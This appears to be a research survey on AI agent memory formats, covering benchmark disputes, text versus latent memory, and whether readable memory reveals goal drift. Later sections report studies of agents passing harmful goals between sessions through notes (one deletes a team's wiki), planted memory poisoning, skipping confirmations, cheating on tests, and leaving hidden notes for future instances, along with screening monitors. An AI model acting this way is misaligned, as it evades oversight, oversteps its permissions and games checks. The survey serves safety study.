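In August 2025, Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* tested whether an agent needs a specialised memory system, using LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long invented conversations. Letta put the conversations in files and gave an agent running on GPT-4o mini tools to search them by meaning or by exact text. The agent scored 74.0%, while Mem0 had reported 68.5% for its own best version. Letta says the agent did well because models learn to use file tools in training and can reword a search that fails. But Letta's software had automatically embedded the files, so the experiment tested text with a vector index, not plain files.

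The 68.5% came from Chhikara and colleagues, who work for Mem0 and had compared it with several rivals. Two of those rivals, Letta and Zep, objected. Letta couldn't work out how Mem0 had loaded the conversations into MemGPT, and said that Mem0 didn't reply when asked. In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep said that Mem0 had set up Zep incorrectly, for example by treating both speakers as the user. Mem0 had scored Zep at 65.99%. Zep's own test gave 75.14%, after Zep corrected an error in its first calculation. According to Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page from a competing product, Mem0 replied that Zep had misconfigured Mem0's system.

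Letta, Mem0 and Zep all sell memory products, and each outperformed its rivals in its own test. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* claims 94.7% on LoCoMo, compared with 91.6% for Mem0.

LoCoMo isn't accurate enough to settle this. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in the reference answers to 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 questions. A perfect system would therefore score about 93.6%, which is less than Zep claims. The auditors also wrote a wrong but on-topic answer to every question, and the model that grades the test accepted 62.81% of these answers. It rejected most answers with wrong names or dates but accepted many vague ones.

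The conversations in LoCoMo are also short, at around 16,000 to 26,000 tokens. In Mem0's own paper, a model given the whole conversation scored about 73%, higher than any version of Mem0. And as Zep points out, LoCoMo has no questions designed to test facts that change, such as who approves releases.

The dispute provides little evidence of how much readability reduces performance, because all three companies stored text. They differed over whether to keep the original conversation or extract facts from it.

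### Original text or rewritten notes?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, compared 12 memory systems using 11 datasets. They aren't completely independent, since two of them work for MemTensor and helped write the paper that introduced MemOS, one of the systems tested. All the systems in their results store text, and none won everywhere:

| What the test required | Best result | How that system stores memory |
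|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from many sessions (LongMemEval) | Zep, 48.0% judged correct | A graph of dated facts |
| Giving exact details from a long conversation (LoCoMo) | MemOS, 11.5% exact matches | Text with labels, vectors and links |
| Completing database tasks (DB-Bench) | MemoChat, 55.4% completed | Topics and summaries with the original messages |

The more elaborate systems were also much slower. Including the time to build the memory, Zep took 155 seconds per question, while the simpler LightMem took under 4 seconds but gave less accurate answers.

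Zhou and colleagues then changed only what LightMem stored. Its answers scored 38.9 out of 100 for word overlap on LoCoMo when it stored the user's original messages, and 15.6 when it stored summaries. Removing filler words while keeping the original phrasing hardly changed the LoCoMo score. On LongMemEval, however, it reduced the share of answers containing the exact correct text from 26.0% to 10.7%, as large a drop as summarising caused.

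A newer model gave a similar result. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, built SOMEM, in which an agent writes Markdown pages about each topic and links every statement to the original messages. They tested it on LoCoMo with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

| What the model could use | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| SOMEM's topic pages and the original messages | 89.0% |
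| The original messages only | 86.0% |
| The topic pages only | 80.3% |
| The whole conversation, with no memory system | 84.2% |
| Mem0 | 80.3% |

Scores fell by almost nine points without the original messages and by three without the agent's own pages. I would not rely on the three-point drop, given what the audit found. The larger drop is harder to dismiss, because lenient marking of vague answers should, if anything, help systems that have lost the details.

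### Threader and the original conversation

Threader, Cai and colleagues' system, goes further and never rewrites anything. As the conversation arrives, a small model classifies each exchange as continuing the current topic or starting a new one. Threader stores each stretch on one topic word for word and makes three embeddings of it: one for the user's words, one for the assistant's and one for both together. If a manager writes "Dana must approve releases" and the assistant replies with a page about release procedures, the manager's sentence still strongly influences the embedding of the user's words.

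The comparison below used GPT-5-mini to answer the questions. EverMemOS, which uses a language model to rewrite conversations as notes, was the strongest competing system overall. PersonaMem tests whether an assistant remembers a user's circumstances and preferences.

| | Mem0 | EverMemOS | Threader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 57.2% | 84.8% | 90.6% |
| PersonaMem | 48.7% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
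| Time to store 100,000 tokens | 21 minutes | 34 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Cost of model calls to store them | $0.19 | $0.75 | None |

Threader is therefore good evidence that a company can keep a readable record and get answers at least as accurate as those from systems that condense it. But Threader wasn't compared with any system that uses latent memory. The cost figures also leave out the text that the answering model reads, which can include up to 12 whole stretches of conversation. The small model that divides conversations was trained partly on LongMemEval's session boundaries, which may have helped Threader on that test, though it also beat the other systems on PersonaMem.

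Rewritten notes did better on some questions about a user's general preferences. With GPT-5-nano, Threader answered 63% of LongMemEval's preference questions correctly, compared with 100% for MemOS. With the stronger GPT-5-mini, Threader reached 97%, apparently because the model could work out the preferences from the original conversation.

### When facts change

The studies' results conflict on updated facts, which matter most to the release agent. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of answers to LongMemEval's questions about such facts that contained the exact correct text. Zep scored 44.4%, a model with the whole history 20.0% and Mem0 15.6%. When Fu and colleagues had a model judge the answers, the whole history scored 92.3%, Mem0 91.0% and SOMEM only 77.6%, although SOMEM had the best overall score.

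The two studies differ in scoring and set-up, so their percentages aren't comparable. Their rankings also differ, with Mem0 near the bottom in one and near the top in the other. I wouldn't use either set of results to choose a format for the approval rule. Retiring outdated entries, as TEPA does, may matter more than the format, and a company can test that with its own agent.

The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of memory system. On LongMemEval, SOMEM beat its closest rival by 2 points when both used GPT-6 Luna. Switching SOMEM to DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its score by almost 14 points, to 90.2%.

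### ElasticMem, the case for latent memory

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, argue that text systems waste space because a long, irrelevant note takes up more of the context window than a short, useful one. Their system learns how much space each memory deserves:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads each chunk of past conversation. The software saves the model's internal states for the last 20 tokens and uses the final one as a search key. It also keeps the chunk's text.
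2. When a question arrives, the model reads it and generates one extra token. The software takes the internal state at that token and retrieves the chunks with the most similar keys.
3. A small network compares the retrieved chunks and gives each a budget of 0 to 20 vectors.
4. If a chunk's budget is 8, the software takes its last 8 saved states, converts them into the form of input embeddings and inserts them into the model's input. A chunk with a budget of 0 adds nothing.
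5. During training, the model attempts each question four times. Training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely, including the choice of budgets.

In the release example, a chunk about Omar's appointment might get 15 vectors and one about the test suite might get none. The saved states come from the end of a chunk, but they also reflect the words before them.

The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks in a simulated home described in text.

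| Test | Best text system | ElasticMem |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem, shorter histories | 68% | 90% |
| PersonaMem, longer histories | 42% | 84% |
| LoCoMo | 42% | 84% |
| LongMemEval | 53% | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 42% | 53% |

On the four question-answering tests, ElasticMem used an average of 443 tokens per question, counting each memory vector as a token. The text systems used between 1,157 and 16,985.

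### Was the comparison with text fair?

The text systems had several disadvantages in the comparison that produced these large gains. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models companies now use for agents. Feng and colleagues trained ElasticMem separately for each type of task, while the text systems had no such training. None of the text systems was Threader or a similar system. The questions were also multiple choice, with ten options for LoCoMo and LongMemEval, so these scores can't be compared with the ones above.

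Feng and colleagues ran a fairer test in which they trained the same model to use text memories, with the same examples and the same number of retrieved chunks:

| Version | LoCoMo | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Text memory, trained on correct answers | 59.9% | 38.0% |
| Text memory, trained with ElasticMem's method | 65.0% | 42.0% |
| The same, with a larger trainable module | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| ElasticMem | 84.1% | 52.9% |

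Training seems to account for more than half of the original 42-point gap on LoCoMo. The remaining 16 points are still a substantial advantage for latent memory, at least with this model. A small model may have trouble finding the useful sentence in 20 chunks of text, but a stronger one may be able to do it without latent memory.

The gains also depend on the training data. A version of ElasticMem trained only on household tasks scored 62% on LoCoMo, below the best trained text version. Training for each task takes 6 to 18 hours on one GPU. Feng and colleagues found that ElasticMem answered faster than other latent systems, but they didn't time it against the text systems.

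Latent memory has done best when the model is small, the range of tasks is narrow and developers can train for those tasks. In other settings it has performed worse than text, as in NextMem's tests on assistant chats. There is even less evidence for parametric memory, and DyPRAG did poorly on questions about simulated conversations.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests ask questions about old conversations. DB-Bench and ALFWorld require an agent to complete tasks, but neither covers months of work by one agent, during which people change jobs and rules lapse. Mem0 itself points out that a benchmark that tests only retrieval doesn't measure whether a system replaces outdated memories. LongMemEval's standard version has only about 115,000 tokens of history per question, which fits in the context window of most current models.

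Tests of inspection are rarer. *MemAudit* gives a model the entire memory store and checks what the model can learn about the user. One system stored its memories as text, but the stores of heavy users held about 768,000 characters, too much for the model's context window. The system's average score fell to 0.130, even though the same model could find useful evidence when it received only the top five search results.

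None of the accuracy figures above accounts for the time it takes to fix a mistake. A system that scores three points lower might still be the better choice if Omar can correct it in five minutes. To measure this, researchers would have to time people replacing Dana with Omar in each system, then check which old information remained and what else had changed.

### Text first, with an index that can be rebuilt

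A company can have much of the speed of vectors and still keep a readable record. The text is the authoritative copy, and software makes everything else from it:

```
#188  text, version 2:   "Omar took over from Dana on 1 June."
      embedding:         made from version 2
      memory vectors:    made from version 1   (out of date)
```

When someone corrects the text, the software discards the old vectors and makes new ones. If it also records which version of the text each vector came from, as in this design, an auditor can spot any that are out of date. ElasticMem takes 79 milliseconds to encode a memory of a few hundred words, so rebuilding the vectors for 5,000 such notes would take less than seven minutes.

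Several recent systems keep text as the authoritative record. *Mem++* (2026) stores each document whole with its date and author, and resolves conflicts between versions only when someone asks a question. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) describes a folder of short notes that point back to the full record of what the agent did. The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the task it came from, so that the agent can check the original before applying the lesson.

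SOMEM has the most thorough safeguards of these designs. The agent can edit its topic pages but not the original messages. Before accepting an edit, ordinary code checks that every source reference leads to a real message, then rebuilds the timeline and the links between pages. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) warns that richer structures make memories harder to update, delete and correct, and these steps avoid that problem. But the code can't check whether a message supports the statement that cites it. "Dana decides what ships" would pass with a reference to the original instruction, because that message exists.

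These hybrids let a person read the stored text, search it for "Dana" and correct it. Threader and SOMEM also give the model text, which a log can record, but ElasticMem gives it vectors. A log of the budgets could show that the chunk about Omar received none and so contributed nothing, but a budget of 15 wouldn't show which information in a chunk the model used. For a rule that controls releases, the company could put the note in the context window as text, which would add about 20 tokens per call, and use vectors for less important memories.

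## Does a readable format help people notice that an agent's goals have changed?

A readable format helps people notice that an agent's goal has changed if the agent has written the new goal down. It helps much less when the goal follows from notes that look harmless, or comes from the model itself. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, a model screened each note before the agent could save it. A bad goal reached and influenced a later session in 27% of runs with screening, down from 58% without it. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether human reviewers would do better.

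### How goals could change after release

Developers test an agent before they deploy it, when it hasn't learned anything on the job. Suppose the release agent always waited for approval in those tests. Over the next six months, it learns that late releases annoy people and that the approver nearly always says yes. It may come to treat publishing on time as its aim and approval as a formality. If it saves that attitude in memory, later sessions will start with it, and so will any other copy of the agent that shares the memory.

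Herd (2025) argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent's goals can change even if its basic values stay the same, because new beliefs change what those values require. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems are people, and save that conclusion. Herd would like developers to block such learning but doubts that they can cleanly separate it from useful learning. In the comments, a user called plex predicted that most current work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will fail on future systems because their goals can change in this way. Herd was less pessimistic, and argued that existing methods still matter because the language model is still the core of a learning agent, but that these methods are probably incomplete.

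Herd also co-wrote a later series of LessWrong posts with Subramani, Arike and others, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, about agents that keep learning after release. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, published by mid-June 2026, describes three ways an agent's goals could change. The agent may learn whatever its job rewards, as salespeople can become more manipulative over time. It may reflect on conflicting goals and rank one above the others, or reduce several values to one simpler principle. Or it may pick up goals from other copies of itself through a shared memory.

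### Bounded and legible updates

The third post's main claim about memory formats is that all these risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable. Bounded updates can move an agent only a limited distance from the version that developers tested, while unbounded updates can move it arbitrarily far. This distinction and the one between legible and inscrutable updates are both matters of degree. For the release agent, they might look like this:

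| | Legible | Inscrutable |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | One page of notes | A small adapter that training can change only slightly |
| **Unbounded** | Unlimited notes, including the agent's own instructions | New weights after every session, with no limit on the change |

Readable updates would give the company three advantages. Someone might read the changed goal in a file. A filter could check what the agent retained as well as what it encountered. And the company could remove the memory to restore the agent it tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also points out that this last step is much harder when the update has changed the model's weights.

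The fourth post in the series, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, recommends memory that people can read, edit and roll back. Its other criteria are whether people can see how the agent retrieves a memory, whether they can detach the memory from the model, and whether the agent mentions a memory in its reasoning when it uses one. A vector store that keeps its source text is easy to read and detach, but it is hard to see how the agent retrieves memories from it. The post predicts that early choices will matter because companies that build tools around text will find it costly to switch.

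### Objections to relying on text

The third post acknowledges that because text is easy to copy, an agent whose learning is all in files could start copies of itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights. The series still treats hidden spread through opaque shared memory as the greater danger.

Text may also not be enough for the hardest research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model with fixed weights can't imitate what a learning algorithm achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. A commenter replied that the model can leave notes for itself, such as where to look first when it meets a similar bug. Byrnes means a much harder task, in which an AI keeps inventing new fields of knowledge without human input. In a passage quoted in the third post, he doubts that language models can do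 this at all, and expects that if they could, they would need continual weight updates.

HunterJay, another LessWrong writer, takes the opposite view about ordinary work. *When Memories Get Good* proposes that an agent keep short notes in its context window and detailed documentation on disk. Using made-up figures, HunterJay estimates that an agent adding 10,000 tokens of notes a day would fill half of a million-token window in 50 days. By then a newer model might be available to take over the notes and compress them. The two views are compatible, because the release agent doesn't have to invent a new science. HunterJay warns that training models to write efficient notes could make the notes dense and hard to read, which would remove much of the safety benefit.

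Competition could push companies toward or away from text memory. The third post predicts that open-source developers will release agents with unbounded updates. If those agents are much more capable, other companies may feel pressure to follow, or may use such agents internally. But text has commercial advantages. In the comments on Herd's essay, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali pointed out that storing separate weights for each user would tie users to particular machines, which wastes computing capacity. Another commenter, gwern, concluded that ChatGPT's 2025 memory used retrieved text and summaries, because ChatGPT either knew something from an earlier session or didn't, with no partial recall.

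### Can a model spot a bad goal in a note?

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a goal could pass from one session to another through memory:

1. In the first session, special instructions give the agent a harmful or unwanted goal. It can't act on the goal yet, for example because it lacks a tool or a permission.
2. The agent works on an ordinary task and can save notes.
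3. A second session starts with normal instructions and an unrelated task. This agent receives the notes and is able to carry out the goal.
4. The goal has carried over if the first agent saved it and the second agent acted on it.

In one scenario, the first agent regards a team's wiki folder as a security threat but can't delete it, so it leaves a note. The second agent then deletes the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating instructions. When the first agent had normal instructions, no second agent pursued the bad goal.

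The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note and discard any that looked malicious. It saw only the note's text. The table shows how often the goal carried over, across 20 scenarios and ten models:

| | All scenarios | Clearly harmful goals | Subtler goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 58% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude screened each note | 27% | 14% | 40% |

Screening worked better on clearly harmful goals because the notes often described the harm openly. Notes about subtler goals could look like ordinary policies or lessons. For the release agent, such a note might read "Publish on schedule and get sign-off afterwards, since approvers rarely object." A reader would need the original conversations to tell whether that was a real company rule.

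Comparing an agent's notes with other notes seems to help. To score the experiment, Das and colleagues used a second model-based judge, which also received the same model's notes on the same task without the bad goal. Its judgments matched people's labels on all 24 notes that people had labelled. The judge's task was easier than an auditor's, because it was told which goal to look for. Still, a company could try something similar by giving the same task to a fresh copy of its agent and comparing the two sets of notes.

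Agents in later sessions sometimes noticed the problem. The researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. In one case, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the inherited goal as malicious and added a warning. After that, the goal stopped carrying over. But in five of the eight cases where memory grew substantially, the goal was still almost as effective after all 100 sessions.

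Switching models didn't reliably stop the note from working either. In half of the model pairs tested, the first model's note worked at least as well on the second model as on the first. This supports the worry that text spreads easily between models, since a note doesn't depend on one model's weights.

Reading only the official memory would also miss some goals. In the study's comparison of defences, goals carried over in 71% of runs with no defence and 34% with screening. With the memory tool removed, goals still carried over in 11% of runs because agents wrote them in ordinary files instead. Das and colleagues therefore favour checking, when an agent is about to act, whether the current task justifies the action.

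The experiment shows that goals can spread this way, but it doesn't measure how often they would, because the researchers supplied the bad goals and searched for instructions that would produce the behaviour. When the instructions described only what the agent cared about, without stating a harmful goal, 18% of runs succeeded. Das and colleagues also cite real cases, in which an early version of Claude left "hidden notes to future instances of itself" and OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own work. In both cases the evidence was text that people could read, though nobody knows how many similar notes they have missed.

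### Goals that no single note contains

An agent can also acquire an unwanted goal from a reasonable request. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked agents to stop seeking confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Each agent wrote its own note about the request. In new sessions, the researchers loaded the notes and gave the agents high-stakes tasks that required asking the user or running a check before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped that step less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

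A small, readable update can still change behaviour a great deal. The main limit on the update is that the company can delete it.

Some of these changes were visible in the text. When users said "you should prioritize speed here", they meant the current task, but only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task. Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the notes recorded a lasting goal. A reviewer who compared the notes with the conversations could have caught many of these. Of 599 notes about skipping confirmation, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. But the broadest notes didn't consistently cause the most unsafe actions, so a reviewer couldn't have used breadth to identify the dangerous ones.

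When the researchers replaced the notes with full transcripts of the earlier sessions, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. A reviewer would find no distortion in these transcripts, because the error occurs when the agent reads them and applies an old request too widely.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and learned, correctly, to update a test when it disagreed with the program. They then worked on a benchmark where the tests contradicted the specification, so the only way to pass was to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate was 29% without memory and 74% with its notes, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

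Several notes can also combine. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study called EvoBreak, in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together. The release agent might have these three notes:

- "Late releases upset customers."
- "Omar usually approves without changes."
- "The publish command works without a sign-off."

All three notes could be true and useful, but together they support publishing without asking Omar. A filter that checks one note at a time would probably accept them all.

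The timing of reviews also matters. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes goal drift as a subtle shift caused by biases that build up in memory, which suggests that regular reviews could catch it early. But in one scenario in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a review at round 59 might have found nothing wrong.

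### Picking out the memory that matters

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could tell which memories would change an agent's behaviour for the worse. Each agent retrieved four memories at a time, and attackers in the benchmark had planted some of them. To find the right answers, the researchers neutralised one memory, replayed the rest of the task and checked what changed. They then trained a small model, DriftGuard, to predict the result without a replay.

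The table shows the share of harmful memories that each detector found when the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag 10% of the others. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the columns are three benchmarks:

| Detector | MINJA | AgentPoison | MPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, given a few examples | 53% | 56% | 40% |
| DriftGuard | 67% | 73% | 55% |

On MPBench, only about 4% of the memories were harmful. In a store of 1,000 memories with 41 harmful ones, Claude would flag about 16 of them, along with 96 harmless ones. A person could check the 112 flagged memories, but would still miss about 25 of the 41 harmful ones.

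Both detectors also received the task and a record of the agent's steps so far. DriftGuard did worse on all three benchmarks without that record, which suggests that a memory's text alone is not enough to predict its effect. In the researchers' illustration, a suspicious-looking memory is harmless, while a routine-looking one leads the agent to send payment details to an attacker. The tested memories were planted, so the results may not apply to goals that an agent develops itself.

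*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) is closer to that case, because it studies memories that build up during normal use. Its detector checks the retrieved memories before the agent responds, and caught 97.0% and 98.4% of risky cases in two tests. Those figures don't include false alarms, which determine how much work a reviewer would have.

### When the goal was there from the start

If a model acquired an unwanted goal in its original training and never wrote it down, a memory audit won't reveal a change, because the goal was there from the start. Herd raises this possibility in the comments, pointing out that learning after release isn't important in *AI 2027*, a fictional account of an AI takeover, because the model is already misaligned.

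A separate memory makes it easier to find where a goal comes from. If the release agent starts publishing without approval, the company can rerun the task without the memory to see whether the notes are responsible. If the agent learns by changing its weights instead, the company needs a saved copy of the original model to make this comparison.

The company could also repeat its pre-release safety tests with the agent's current memory attached. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. According to the third post, repeated testing would be expensive, and developers can't easily create a realistic substitute for months of memory before release.

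One commenter on that post suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its outputs do, because those choices are harder to fake. The notes that passed Claude's screening are a reason for caution, since an agent can record a bad goal as a sensible lesson. The fourth post proposes experiments that would provide better evidence, such as training a model with conflicting goals and observing how it resolves them. Researchers could then show reviewers the agent's memory from before and after its goals changed, mix in memories from agents whose goals stayed the same, and count how often the reviewers can tell which is which.
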